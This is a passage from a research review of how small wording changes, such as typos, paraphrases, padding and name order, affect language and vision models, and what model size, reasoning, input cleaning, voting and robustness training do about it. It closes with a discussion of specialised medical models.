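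### Whether models know facts only in familiar words

A model can also depend on wording without having seen the test question. It may have read a fact many times in similar sentences but fail to recognise it in an unusual one. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for this inside ten open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal vectors, to distinguish true statements from false ones. They then altered the statements with typos, stray punctuation, translation or Yoda-style inverted word order.

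To measure how unfamiliar a statement was, they used perplexity, which is high when a model finds the text improbable. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log P(token | earlier tokens))

If a model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Haller and colleagues checked perplexity on OLMo, a model whose training text is public, and found that statements with high perplexity contained rarer sequences of words.

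The researchers scored the probes by the chance that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With Llama 3.1 8B and simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals, the score was at least 0.96 for the original wording and fell as the wording became less familiar. Scores also fell with less familiar wording on three other sets of questions, fastest for Llama 3.1 70B and hardly at all for Gemma 3 4B. The signal weakened even for questions that the model had answered correctly in their usual form. The researchers trained new probes on the altered statements, which ruled out the possibility that the signal had only moved to where the old probes could not detect it.

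These results fit the idea that models store facts in a form tied to familiar wording, but they don't establish it. Typos make a statement both less familiar and harder to read, and perplexity doesn't distinguish between these effects. Some findings also count against the idea. Translation into French or Spanish weakened the signal considerably without measurably raising perplexity. Questions on high-school US history were more fragile than those on electrical engineering, even though their wording was more familiar.

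The training experiment by Janeiro and colleagues, described earlier, is better evidence of causation because it changed the wording of the training text but kept the facts the same. Familiar phrasing alone can therefore affect scores, at least in small models scored by log-likelihood.

### Knowing the numbers but choosing the famous river

A shortcut is clearest when a model has the knowledge it needs and doesn't use it. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked ten open-weight models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for the length of each river. It covered ten quantities in this way, including the populations of cities and the heights of buildings. Comparing the numbers a model gave led to the right answer more often than asking the model to make the comparison directly.

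Lehmann and colleagues suspected three cues. A model might prefer the name that comes first (or second), the more popular name, or the name that tends to appear near words like "longest". In ordinary questions these cues often agree with the truth, and with each other. The researchers therefore chose a set in which each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the others, and calculated this ratio:

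risk ratio = accuracy when the cue points to the right answer ÷ accuracy when it points to the wrong one

If a model is right 80% of the time when the longer river comes first and 40% when it comes second, the ratio for order is 2. A ratio of 1 means that the cue makes no difference. The smallest Qwen model had a ratio close to 2 for order. The effect of popularity was smaller, with ratios of about 1.1 to 1.25, and that of nearby words was the smallest, at about 1.05 to 1.15. For the smallest models, a simple formula based on these three cues predicted the choice better than the models' own numbers did. Models with about 32 billion parameters relied more on stored knowledge, as did all the models when they wrote out their reasoning first.

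Swapping the two names doesn't change the question's meaning, so the effect of order is brittleness in the strict sense. But it isn't obviously a learned shortcut. Famous rivers tend to be long, so training would reward a preference for them. The order of the names would predict length only if writers usually put the longer river first, which the study did not measure. The effect of popularity is therefore better evidence for shortcut learning, although it is weaker than the effect of order.

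### Patterns that people don't see

In 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image-recognition networks fail on adversarial images because they use real patterns that people can't see. The researchers altered photographs very slightly so that a network mistook, for example, a dog for a cat, then gave each photograph the mistaken label. The labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained only on these photographs still did far better than chance on ordinary ones. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to tell cats from dogs in normal pictures. They called these patterns non-robust features because they predict the label well until someone changes them slightly.

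Texture is a more visible cue that networks may use differently from people. A study in *iScience* in September 2026, led by Biyu J. He of New York University, compared people with more than 200 image-recognition networks. *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) reports that the researchers separately altered the overall shape, internal parts and texture of objects. When only the overall shape was available, people did better than the networks. Some networks mistook cats for crossword puzzles, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026).

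A silhouette removes information instead of presenting it differently, so this is a harsher test than a change of wording. It still shows that people can manage with a cue that the networks use less well. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* found a similar gap with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. When asked to, people named the shape correctly in 87% of trials and the texture in 56%. Five leading networks, given no such instruction, got the shape in 35% and the texture in 27%. These networks were poor at both and trailed people by more on shape, but they did not prefer texture overall.

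Researchers disagree about the cause. Voss reports that He's team mainly suspects training on large sets of photographs in which texture reliably goes with the label. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, instead blames the design of convolutional networks, which process an image through small local filters, and argues that more data will not fix the problem. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects the premise of a texture bias. That study suppressed cues in a controlled way and found that networks rely on different cues for ordinary photographs, satellite-type images and medical scans. Finding the same weakness in 200 networks doesn't show which explanation is right, because the networks can share both training data and parts of their design.

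### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation makes at least one prediction that the others don't.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Evidence from more recent models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memorised test questions | Models do worse on new versions of published questions, but not on altered versions of questions they have never seen | GPT-4o lost 0.1 points on new versions of maths problems, and o1-mini gained 1.5 |
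| Familiar phrasing | Models do worse as the wording gets rarer, even if the question is new and easy to read | Paraphrasing cost Claude Opus 4.5 at most 0.4 points, but GPT-5 with minimal reasoning up to 5.7 |
| Patterns that people don't use | Models react to changes that people consider irrelevant, even in familiar material, and can succeed where people see no pattern | More than 200 image networks did worse than people on overall shape in 2026 |

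On this evidence, memorised questions are at most a small part of the problem for the leading commercial models. The evidence will get harder to interpret, though, because Apple published the altered maths problems in 2024. A newer model that does equally well on the original and altered versions may have seen both in training.

Familiar phrasing seems to matter more for some models and tasks than others. It can't explain much of Opus 4.5's behaviour on exam questions, where runs of extra spaces did far more harm than paraphrases. The strange spacing is unfamiliar too, but it also breaks up the tokens. But in the word-limit experiment with models from spring 2026, a less common phrasing of a simple instruction could greatly reduce compliance. The third explanation has good support in vision. Its equivalent in text would be a sequence of tokens that predicts the answer and means nothing to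 a reader, and none of these language experiments looked for one.

### When a small edit should change the answer

A model can also fail by ignoring a small edit that matters. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) took 50 problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to replace decisive words, such as "max" with "min". Six commercial models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then wrote programs for the altered problems. The researchers ran those programs on the original problems' tests. A program that passed had presumably solved the original problem instead of the altered one.

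The share of programs that still passed was 46% with the original function name in the prompt and 34% with a neutral one, so the models were partly recognising the problem from its name. The pass rate fell as the prompts accumulated up to ten replacements, ending below 30% for most models. It was presumably higher than 46% after only one replacement.

These figures are only a rough guide to how often models miss a decisive word. Ismailov and Asanova counted every program that failed the old tests as having adapted to the new problem, but some may just have been wrong, since the models failed about 8–15% of the problems even before any changes. Some replacements may also not have changed what a correct program does, so a correct program would still pass the old tests. This is likely in another part of the study, which replaced ordinary words with obscure ones. When "non-space characters" became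 "non-space phonemes", every model kept its usual solution, but a programmer might well have done the same, because a phoneme is a unit of sound and the new request makes little sense.

Ismailov and Asanova also deleted 10% of the remaining words at each of ten steps, and about 85% of programs still passed when the function name was left in place. (They describe the end point as 90% deleted, but ten such steps would leave 35% of the text, as 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35.) By the usual measures, this model is very robust. But it fills in missing words by relying on a familiar problem, and that reliance can also make it fail to recognise a new problem.

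A low flip rate is therefore not enough to show that a model is robust. Tests of robustness, and training meant to improve it, need both edits that should change the answer and edits that shouldn't. A model trained only on edits that shouldn't change the answer may learn to ignore small changes altogether.

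## What size, reasoning and other repairs do for a general model

Larger general-purpose models usually lose less accuracy to small edits than smaller ones, but size helps much more with some edits than with others. Letting a model reason before it answers makes it more accurate but barely steadier, and in a small test of GPT-5.4, typos did more damage with reasoning switched on. Spell-checking, voting and extra training all help in some conditions, but some do harm in others. Brittleness has shrunk as models have improved, but no practical repair tested so far removes it.

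### Why a smooth fit may take many parameters

A mathematical result gives one reason to expect small models to be brittle. Suppose a model learns from n examples, each described by d numbers (such as the brightness of d pixels), and some of the labels are noisy. The model generally needs about n parameters to match all n labels. Bubeck and Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) that it needs about n × d parameters to match them smoothly, meaning that small changes to the input change the output only slightly.

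They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, L, which is the largest ratio between a change in the model's output and the change in the input that caused it. Consider a model with p parameters that fits its data more closely than the noise should allow. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its L obeys this law:

L ≥ √(n × d ÷ p)

With a million examples and d = 100, a model with a million parameters has an L of at least about 10, so for some inputs a change of 0.01 moves the output by about 0.1. With 100 million parameters, the minimum L falls to 1.

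The proof starts with a single model, fixed before anyone looks at the data. In high dimensions, the outputs of a smooth function cluster tightly around their average, so a smooth model is very unlikely to match labels that vary at random. The probability that it matches all n labels is at most about exp(−n × d ÷ L²). Training can choose among many models, so the proof multiplies this probability by the number of meaningfully different models with p parameters, which is only about eᵖ. The chance that any of them matches all the labels is therefore tiny unless p is at least n × d ÷ L², which is the same formula rearranged.

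The theorem assumes that the inputs have the clustering property, called isoperimetry, as points spread evenly over a sphere do. It also assumes that the labels are noisy and the parameters are limited in size. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes two of the original assumptions. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) gives a version with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512 in front of the square root. The formula is therefore a better guide to how smoothness depends on model size than to the value of L.

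Taken at face value, the law counts against small models. Training a small model to imitate a large one doesn't avoid this problem, because the small model's limit improves by a logarithmic factor at most. Bubeck and Sellke also compared the law with real data, though they call the comparison highly speculative. For 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the law suggests that a robust model needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments, models became robust at between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, the law suggests 10 to 100 billion parameters, at least ten times as many as the robust networks of 2021 had.

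It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. The law doesn't apply to a model that stops training before it fits the noise, and a language model doesn't reproduce most of its training text exactly. L also describes the worst case over a continuous space, whereas a typo replaces one token with another. And the law sets only a minimum size, so a huge model can meet it and still be brittle. The minimum p depends on n × d, so a small model for a narrow field, with fewer examples and less varied inputs, doesn't need as many parameters as a general-purpose one.

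### What happens as models get larger

Brittlebench compares models within two open-weight families. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, under the worst edit of each kind.

| Model | Edits to words | Padding | Added context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion parameters | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 |
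| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 |

Making Qwen eight times as large reduced its loss from word edits by less than two points, well within the margin of error. Padding hurt the mid-sized Qwen model most. Size helped Llama more, especially on inputs with padding or added context, but the smaller Llama model was unusually weak to begin with.

The type of typo matters too. When Zhu and colleagues put errors in 10% of the words in school maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B lost 18 points to keyboard errors and 28 to swapped letters. Llama 3.3 70B lost 1 point and 13 points respectively. Size didn't help in the older Llama 2 family. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, cites a study in which the standard deviation between prompts was 13.3 points for Llama 2 7B and 15.6 for Llama 2 70B.

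Paraphrases designed to cause errors mislead GPT-5 much less often than they mislead smaller models. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause wrong answers, then tested the paraphrases on factual questions that other models had answered correctly in the original wording. On one set, SimpleQuestions, a single paraphrase produced a wrong answer 40.1% of the time for Qwen 2.5 3B, 34.6% for Qwen 2.5 32B and 9.9% for GPT-5. With five paraphrases per question, at least one produced a wrong answer for 86.7%, 71.2% and 26.0% of questions, respectively.

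These rates overstate the effect of ordinary rewording, since Yu and colleagues trained the paraphraser to find weaknesses in Qwen 2.5 3B. They may also exaggerate the gap between the models. The smallest Qwen model answered only 21% of the original questions correctly, against 55% for GPT-5, so a larger share of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses. If it then guesses wrong on the paraphrase, that counts as a failure to handle the rewording.

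Better models' scores also have less room to vary. Xie, Liang and colleagues, in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, found across 132,000 prompt variants that higher average performance went with lower variance. This is partly arithmetic, because a right-or-wrong score varies less as accuracy approaches 100%.

### Recovering from a wrong step

Size helps more clearly when a model has to notice a mistake. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models maths problems with the first few steps of each solution and asked them to finish. They had corrupted the steps in some cases. The table shows the accuracy of eight of the models on 100 problems when one calculation in the given steps had a wrong result.

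| Model | Correct steps | One wrong calculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| Mistral Large | 97% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

In one problem, the steps gave 42 + 14 as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o mini continued from 54 and got the wrong answer. Given a similar error, Gemini 3 Flash labelled it a typo and redid the sum.

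Other kinds of corruption lowered accuracy less. Changing the units partway through lowered it by 8.6 points on average, a false claim attributed to the problem's author by 2.8, missing steps by 2.2 and superfluous remarks by 0.4. To measure the effect of size, Aravindan and Kejriwal divided each model's accuracy with corrupted steps by its accuracy with correct ones. For wrong calculations, this ratio rose by 0.19 with each tenfold increase in size. For changed units it rose by 0.07, and for the rest by 0.03 or less. The sizes of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models are guesses, so these increases are rough estimates.

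This experiment doesn't measure brittleness as defined here, because a wrong calculation is false information rather than a change of wording. The superfluous remarks are closest to a test of brittleness, but in the paper's example they reveal the final answer, which makes it easy for a model to answer correctly. The study is still relevant because a typo can cause a model to get its first step wrong, and larger models seem better at recovering from such mistakes.

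### Reasoning before answering

If large models can catch mistakes, writing out their reasoning might also help them cope with typos. Romanou and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 on their six multiple-choice benchmarks, using the three word-level edits that do the most damage (typos, deleted function words and runs of extra spaces).

| | Original questions | Edited questions | Accuracy drop |
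| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without written reasoning | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points |
| With written reasoning | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points |

Reasoning cut the error rate on the edited questions by 1.43 points, from 10.79% to 9.36%. But it also cut errors on the original questions by 1.02 points, so only 0.41 points came from greater robustness. The accuracy drop from the original to the edited questions shrank by about 15% (the paper reports 17% because it divides by the smaller drop). The effect is statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice.

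All four scores are well above the model's 78.64% in the main results. One likely reason is that this analysis left out every question for which a program couldn't extract an answer. If the edits made answers harder to extract, some of the damage is missing from the table.

Romanou and colleagues also had GPT-5 rate the reasoning from 0 to 100. Edits lowered the rating by about two points, and better-rated reasoning more often led to the right answer. They conclude that reasoning helps only when the edit hasn't made the reasoning worse. This is plausible, but it rests on a correlation, and GPT-5 may have rated reasoning higher because it ended in the right answer.

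Zhu and colleagues got a more worrying result with GPT-5.4. They ran it with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high, using 100 examples from each of four benchmarks, with errors in 10% of the words. One of the benchmarks, PIQA, tests common sense about physical objects. The table shows the drop in accuracy in points, with a minus sign for a gain.

| Benchmark | Keyboard errors, reasoning off | Keyboard errors, reasoning on | Swapped letters, reasoning off | Swapped letters, reasoning on |
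| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ | 11 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| PIQA | 16 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| HellaSwag | 6 | 23 | −3 | 8 |
| GSM8K | 4 | 9 | 15 | 23 |
| Average | 9.3 | 14.7 | 5.0 | 8.7 |

The evidence is thin for Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning amplifies the damage. If the two runs were independent samples, the difference between 9.3 and 14.7 would have a margin of error of about seven points, though using the same questions in both should narrow it somewhat. Most of the difference comes from HellaSwag. Averaged over the other three benchmarks, keyboard errors lowered scores by 10.3 points with reasoning off and 12.0 with it on. The loss on maths problems with swapped letters is also hard to interpret, because some of the swaps change the correct answer. Still, the test suggests that reasoning doesn't solve the problem, since the model lost a lot of accuracy to typos even with it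 switched on.

An accuracy drop can also mislead when reasoning changes accuracy on clean input. GPT-4o solved 42% of clean maths problems when it answered directly and 90% when it reasoned step by step. With swapped letters, it solved 40% directly and 70% with reasoning. Reasoning increased the drop from 2 points to 20, but users who make typos would still get more correct answers with it.

Two other studies tested newer models on different tasks. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five frontier models with reasoning off and at its lightest setting. Their verdicts agreed across paraphrases 90% to 100% of the time in both modes, so there was little for reasoning to improve. But with reasoning off, three of the five models changed their verdict in 20% to 30% of cases when the people described belonged to a different demographic group, and turning reasoning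 on made these changes much rarer. *SyntaxBench* (2026) covers tasks that involve individual characters. Reasoning made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on four of these tasks, and Qwen3.6-27B did better without it when the prompt included one worked example. These tasks don't involve misspelled questions, but they show that reasoning can't always make up for a weakness in how models read text.

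### Cleaning the input

The most obvious repair is to correct the text before the model reads it. Zhu and colleagues tested three repairs on Llama 3.1 8B: a spell-checker, a warning in the prompt about possible errors, and having the model rewrite the question first. They also tried Llama 3.3 70B as the rewriter. The table converts their results into extra correct answers per 100 questions.

| Repair | BoolQ, keyboard errors | BoolQ, swapped letters | GSM8K, keyboard errors | GSM8K, swapped letters |
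| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spell-checker | +3 | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| Warning in the prompt | −15 | −8 | −4 | −7 |
| Model rewrites the question | −60 | −62 | +8 | 0 |
| Larger model rewrites it | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The spell-checker's effects are so small that chance could explain all of them. When the smaller model rewrote BoolQ questions, it also altered the passage that contained the answer, and accuracy with keyboard errors fell from 73% to 13%. The larger model did no harm, but it helped in only one of four conditions.

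Zhu and colleagues then built a corrector that looked for unusual word fragments. It was fairly good at finding damaged words but restored the right one only 67–70% of the time, and it didn't significantly improve accuracy for any of four models on either benchmark. Wrong corrections can be worse than typos because a fluent but wrong word hides an error that a fragment would reveal. Swapped digits give a corrector nothing to detect. Accuracy recovered completely when the researchers put back the original tokens, so the difficulty lies in working out what the user meant to write.

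Padding is easier to deal with, because a short program can strip stray quotation marks and blank lines from both ends of a prompt without guessing. It does need exceptions for text such as code, where layout can affect the meaning.

### Voting over several wordings

Instead of repairing the question, one can ask it in several ways and take the most common answer. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time under each of three wordings, independently. The majority is right if all three answers are right or exactly two are:

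0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Voting across different wordings of a question would raise accuracy from 80% to 89.6%, and nearly halve the number of errors, if failures under each wording were independent. But a model that doesn't know a fact will get it wrong however the question is worded. The table shows three models with the same average accuracy.

| Pattern of errors | One wording | Majority of three |
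| --- | --- | --- |
| Every question is right under 80% of wordings | 80% | 89.6% |
| 80% of questions are always right, 20% always wrong | 80% | 80% |
| 75% of questions are always right, 25% are right under a fifth of wordings | 80% | 77.6% |

In the last row, voting makes the results worse because it moves each question towards the answer the model gives most often, which hurts when that answer is wrong.

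The results of Yu and colleagues suggest that errors tend to recur on the same questions. A single paraphrase made GPT-5 fail on 9.9% of questions. If failures were independent, at least one of five paraphrases would cause a failure on 41% of questions (1 − 0.901⁵), but the actual figure was 26%.

Voting still helps on average. *Mind Your Format* (2024) combined the predictions from several prompt templates, and accuracy rose for every model tested. Most of the benefit came from the first four or five templates. However, using five wordings takes five times as many queries, and someone has to check that the wordings mean the same thing. If a program generates them from a garbled question, they can all repeat the same misreading. Voting is also awkward for long answers because they rarely match word for word. Repeating an identical prompt and voting on the answers is simpler, but it averages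 out only the randomness between runs.

### Fixed formats and calibration

Telling a model what form its answer should take prevents many of the scoring errors described earlier. This helps less with typos. The models in Brittlebench had to reply with the letter of an option and still lost accuracy. Xie and colleagues report that explicit instructions and a field's technical terms make results more stable, and both are easy to add. But there may be no single best wording. In Sadrieh's experiments, one template was rarely the best or worst for every question, and 54% of the variability came from how a particular wording interacted with a particular question.

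Worked examples can also show a model the right format, but they can make it more sensitive to typos. When Romanou and colleagues added examples to the prompt, the performance drop caused by typos grew from 7.5 points to 18.3 for Qwen3-32B but shrank from 7.5 to 6.2 for Llama 3.3 70B.

Calibration corrects a model's tendency to favour certain answers. The version Sadrieh describes starts by giving the model an empty question, such as "N/A". Suppose the model assigns 60% to option A and 40% to B. Since there was no question, this preference for A is pure bias. If the model then gives A 55% and B 45% on a real question, dividing these by the first probabilities yields 0.92 for A and 1.13 for B, so the corrected answer is B. The method needs the probabilities behind the answers, which a company may not disclose, and a new estimate of the bias for each task.

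### Training on many wordings

The repairs described so far leave the model unchanged, so its sensitivity returns when users stop applying them. Further training can change the model, but only if users have its weights or the supplier offers fine-tuning. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods, covering both types, on eight open-weight models and 52 tasks. It mainly tested small formatting changes, such as different separators. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) compared training methods under larger changes of wording and structure.

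Sadrieh and Štefánik trained four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with different kinds of task. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by how closely the words matched a reference answer. Training on many templates instead of one helped the small models most. Under the worst template, Llama 3.2 1B's score rose from 0.210 to 0.363 and Qwen3 0.6B's from 0.308 to 0.449. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, several of the methods significantly lowered the score under the worst template. With every method, the gap between the best and worst templates remained at 40–57% of performance, though some of that gap may come from scoring by word matching.

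The order of the training examples also mattered. The most reliable method used only one template in each batch (the group of examples used for one update of the weights). Mixing all the templates for an example in one batch narrowed the gap mainly by making the best template worse. A likely reason is that different wordings push the same weight in opposite directions, which happened for 57–64% of the weights. If three wordings would change a weight by +3, +2 and −4, the average change is +0.33, so the weight hardly moves.

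In his thesis, Sadrieh tried keeping only the changes that agree with the majority. In this example, that means averaging +3 and +2 and moving the weight by 2.5. When training adjusted all of a model's weights, this nearly halved the variation between wordings of the same question, with little loss of accuracy. This is the most promising result of the group, but it comes from small models, and nobody has reported it for a frontier model.

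Yu and colleagues instead used harder paraphrases. They rewarded a generator for paraphrases that kept a question's meaning but made a model answer wrongly. In what they call a lightweight study, fine-tuning on these paraphrases made models more accurate on reworded questions. However, some paraphrases change the question's meaning. On TruthfulQA, another model judged 87% of them to be faithful. If the other 13% stayed in the training data with the original answers, a model would learn to ignore differences that matter.

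### Rewarding consistent answers

A consistency loss penalises a model during training when two wordings of a question lead to different outputs. One such method, PPCL, minimises this sum:

loss = λ₁ × error on the original + λ₂ × error on the paraphrase + λ₃ × difference between the two outputs

The λs set how much each part of the loss counts. If λ₃ is too large, a model could reduce the loss by giving similar answers to every input, so the error terms have to keep it accurate.

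Sadrieh and Štefánik found that PPCL rarely did better than training on varied templates. In both Llama models, it made outputs more alike on the kinds of task used in training, but this advantage disappeared on new kinds. They also tested CoIN, which pulls together the internal vectors of prompts with the same meaning and pushes apart those of prompts that look alike but mean different things. This should in principle keep a model from ignoring an edit that matters. CoIN gave the best average score for Qwen3-8B but no advantage for the other three models. Its effect was strong when the model had processed the prompt and answer together, but nearly absent when it had processed only the prompt, which is all it has in actual use.

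Both methods treat an answer as a whole, which can hide an important change, such as a wrong dose in an otherwise almost identical summary of a patient's record. In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore split each output into segments, match the segments from the original and edited prompts, and penalise those whose meaning has shifted most. They also limit how far fine-tuning can move the model from its starting point. They report that summaries became more stable under typos, deletions, synonyms and paraphrases, with competitive quality on clean text. They also report that the benefit carried over to new datasets better than with ordinary consistency losses. In the main experiments, the segments were stretches of text between punctuation marks, so the surrounding words in a long sentence could still hide a wrong dose.

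## Why a specialised model might be steadier, and what medical comparisons show

A model for a narrow task can be steadier than a general-purpose one if it accepts fewer kinds of input, because there are fewer ways to present the same case and its owners can test a larger share of them. Medical knowledge alone doesn't help in this way, because a medical chatbot still accepts any text. In the most careful comparison so far, small language models with extra medical training were no steadier overall than general ones when someone reworded a question. The comparison included no frontier models, so it can't show whether a medical model is steadier than GPT or Claude.

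### Why a narrow task is easier to test

Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide how urgently patients need an appointment. Staff enter each case in a form with ten fields, such as age group and level of pain, and each field has five permitted values. The form allows 5¹⁰ different inputs, or about 9.8 million. At ten answers a second, one computer could run the model on all of them in eleven days.

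A chatbot that accepts 50-token messages from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000⁵⁰, or 10²⁵⁰, possible inputs. Nearly all are gibberish, but even if only 20 tokens made sense at each position, there would be about 10⁶⁵ sensible messages, far too many to test them all.

The form also prevents most brittleness. Each combination of values can be entered in only one way, so typos, paraphrases and stray quotation marks never reach the model. Staff can still disagree about a case. For example, one nurse may enter "moderate" pain and another "severe". If the values in every field run from low to high, about 78 million pairs of inputs differ by one such step (10 fields × 4 steps × 5⁹ settings of the other fields). A computer could compare the stored answers for all of them, but people would have to decide which steps should change the answer.

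A full test can show that the model is steady but not that it is right, because nobody knows the right answer for 9.8 million imaginary patients. The form also leaves out any symptom its designers didn't think of. And if a second language model fills in the form from the patient's own words, the system becomes brittle again at that step.

Testers can check a free-text model by sampling instead. A model that failed on 0.1% of inputs would have a 5% chance of passing 3,000 random tests in a row (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05), so passing all 3,000 is good evidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. But the result applies only if the test messages resemble those that users later send, and it offers little protection against an attacker who searches for inputs that make the model fail.

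### What a medical chatbot does not gain

Developers of specialised models can choose the training data, check it and include the abbreviations that staff use. A hospital can run a small model on its own computers, which keeps patients' records in the building. It can also keep the same version for years, so old test results stay valid.

The last two advantages come from having a copy of the model, not from its medical training. Any open-weight model, including a general-purpose one, can run locally in a fixed version. Some specialised tools offer neither advantage. OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering tool that many American doctors use, runs on its company's servers. It has no version number, so in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) could identify the version they tested only by its date.

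Restricting a model's inputs is also a separate choice from specialising its knowledge. A hospital could use the ten-field form with GPT, or let patients type whatever they like into a medical model.

| | Users type free text | Users fill in a fixed form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General model | An ordinary chatbot | GPT behind a form |
| Medical model | A medical chatbot | A model trained only on completed forms |

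Moving right across the table restricts the inputs the model can receive, which reduces the number of possible inputs from 10²⁵⁰ to 9.8 million. Moving down changes what the model has learned but doesn't reduce the number of possible inputs.

Some systems accept free text but allow only a few possible answers. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes one that sorts patients' requests. Its model, MacBERT, has 0.1 billion parameters and was trained on the hospital's own data. It sorted requests better than the general model Qwen2.5-7B and the medical chatbot HuatuoGPT-II, although the paper notes that neither of those was trained on the hospital's data. A fixed list of answers stops a model from inventing categories, but a change of wording can still move a request from one category to another. The paper says MacBERT learned to use refill keywords, among other cues, and a patient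 might misspell or omit these. Patients at another hospital may also write differently. Researchers call such a difference between training data and the data a model receives in use a distribution shift, and a narrowly trained model can be especially exposed to it.

### Four ways to specialise a model

Training a model from scratch gives developers the most control over the data, but it is expensive. The best-known example is BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model that the financial data company Bloomberg announced in 2023. About half of its training text was financial and the rest was general. In later comparisons, GPT-4 beat it on several financial tasks despite having no special financial training.

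Fine-tuning starts from an existing model and is much cheaper. Developers can continue training the model to predict the next token, using medical text. Meditron-7B, for example, is a version of Llama 2 trained further on medical abstracts and clinical guidelines. Developers can instead train the model on questions with good answers, which also teaches it how to respond. *Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine* (2023) describes another option, in which the language model only turns a document into a list of numbers. A separate model then uses the numbers for a single task, such as predicting from a discharge summary whether a patient will return to hospital.

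Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. Suppose the large model gives option A a probability of 70%, B 25% and C 5%. The small model learns to reproduce all three numbers, so it learns that A is the best answer and that B is more plausible than C. It also learns to reproduce the large model's mistakes.

Retrieval gives a model information without changing its weights, by searching a collection of documents, such as medical guidelines, and adding the most relevant passages to the prompt. The owners can update the collection without retraining the model, and doctors can check the sources. But two wordings of a question may bring up different passages, and the answers may differ even when the passages are the same. Alkaeed and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yun and colleagues in which models contradicted themselves when answering positively and negatively slanted versions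 of the same question about a treatment, although the evidence in the prompt was the same.

All four methods change what a model knows or can look up. None of them limits what a user can type.

### What fine-tuning can take away

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at things it used to do well, because it changes the weights those skills depend on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In a model with a single weight, w, the error might be (w − 1)² on general tasks and (w − 3)² on medical tasks. The general model has w = 1. Training on medical examples alone moves w to 3, which removes the medical error but raises the general error from 0 to 4. Training on an equal mix of both moves w to 2, where each error is 1. A real model has billions of weights, so there may be a setting that suits both kinds of task, but nothing in training on medical text alone pushes the weights towards it.

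How much a model forgets seems to depend on how its developers train it. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma, Google's medical version of its Gemma 3 model, did only slightly worse on general benchmarks than Gemma models of the same size. By contrast, the medical model MediChat-LLaMA 3 answered 59% of one set of diagnosis questions correctly, compared with 80% for the general model Llama 3.1. Alkaeed and colleagues suggest that forgetting may be the reason. But MediChat's name indicates that it was built on Llama 3, not the later Llama 3.1, so it may have started from a weaker model.

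Fine-tuning can also distort a model's judgement without erasing what it knows. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared Llama 3.1 8B with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text. When the models had to pick the right definition of a medical term from five, the general model got 76.1% right and UltraMedical 74.1%, a gap that could be chance. When they had to judge whether a term was jargon in its context, the general model got 58.8% right and UltraMedical 53.1%, where guessing would give 50%. UltraMedical called too many terms jargon, which accounts for 367 of the 368 terms that it alone got wrong.

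The answer key for the jargon test is doubtful, though. All the terms came from a collection in which experts had marked words that laypeople would find hard. Keng and Sun then relabelled some terms as ordinary because their definitions resembled an everyday meaning in Wiktionary. When UltraMedical labelled those terms as jargon, its labels matched the experts'.

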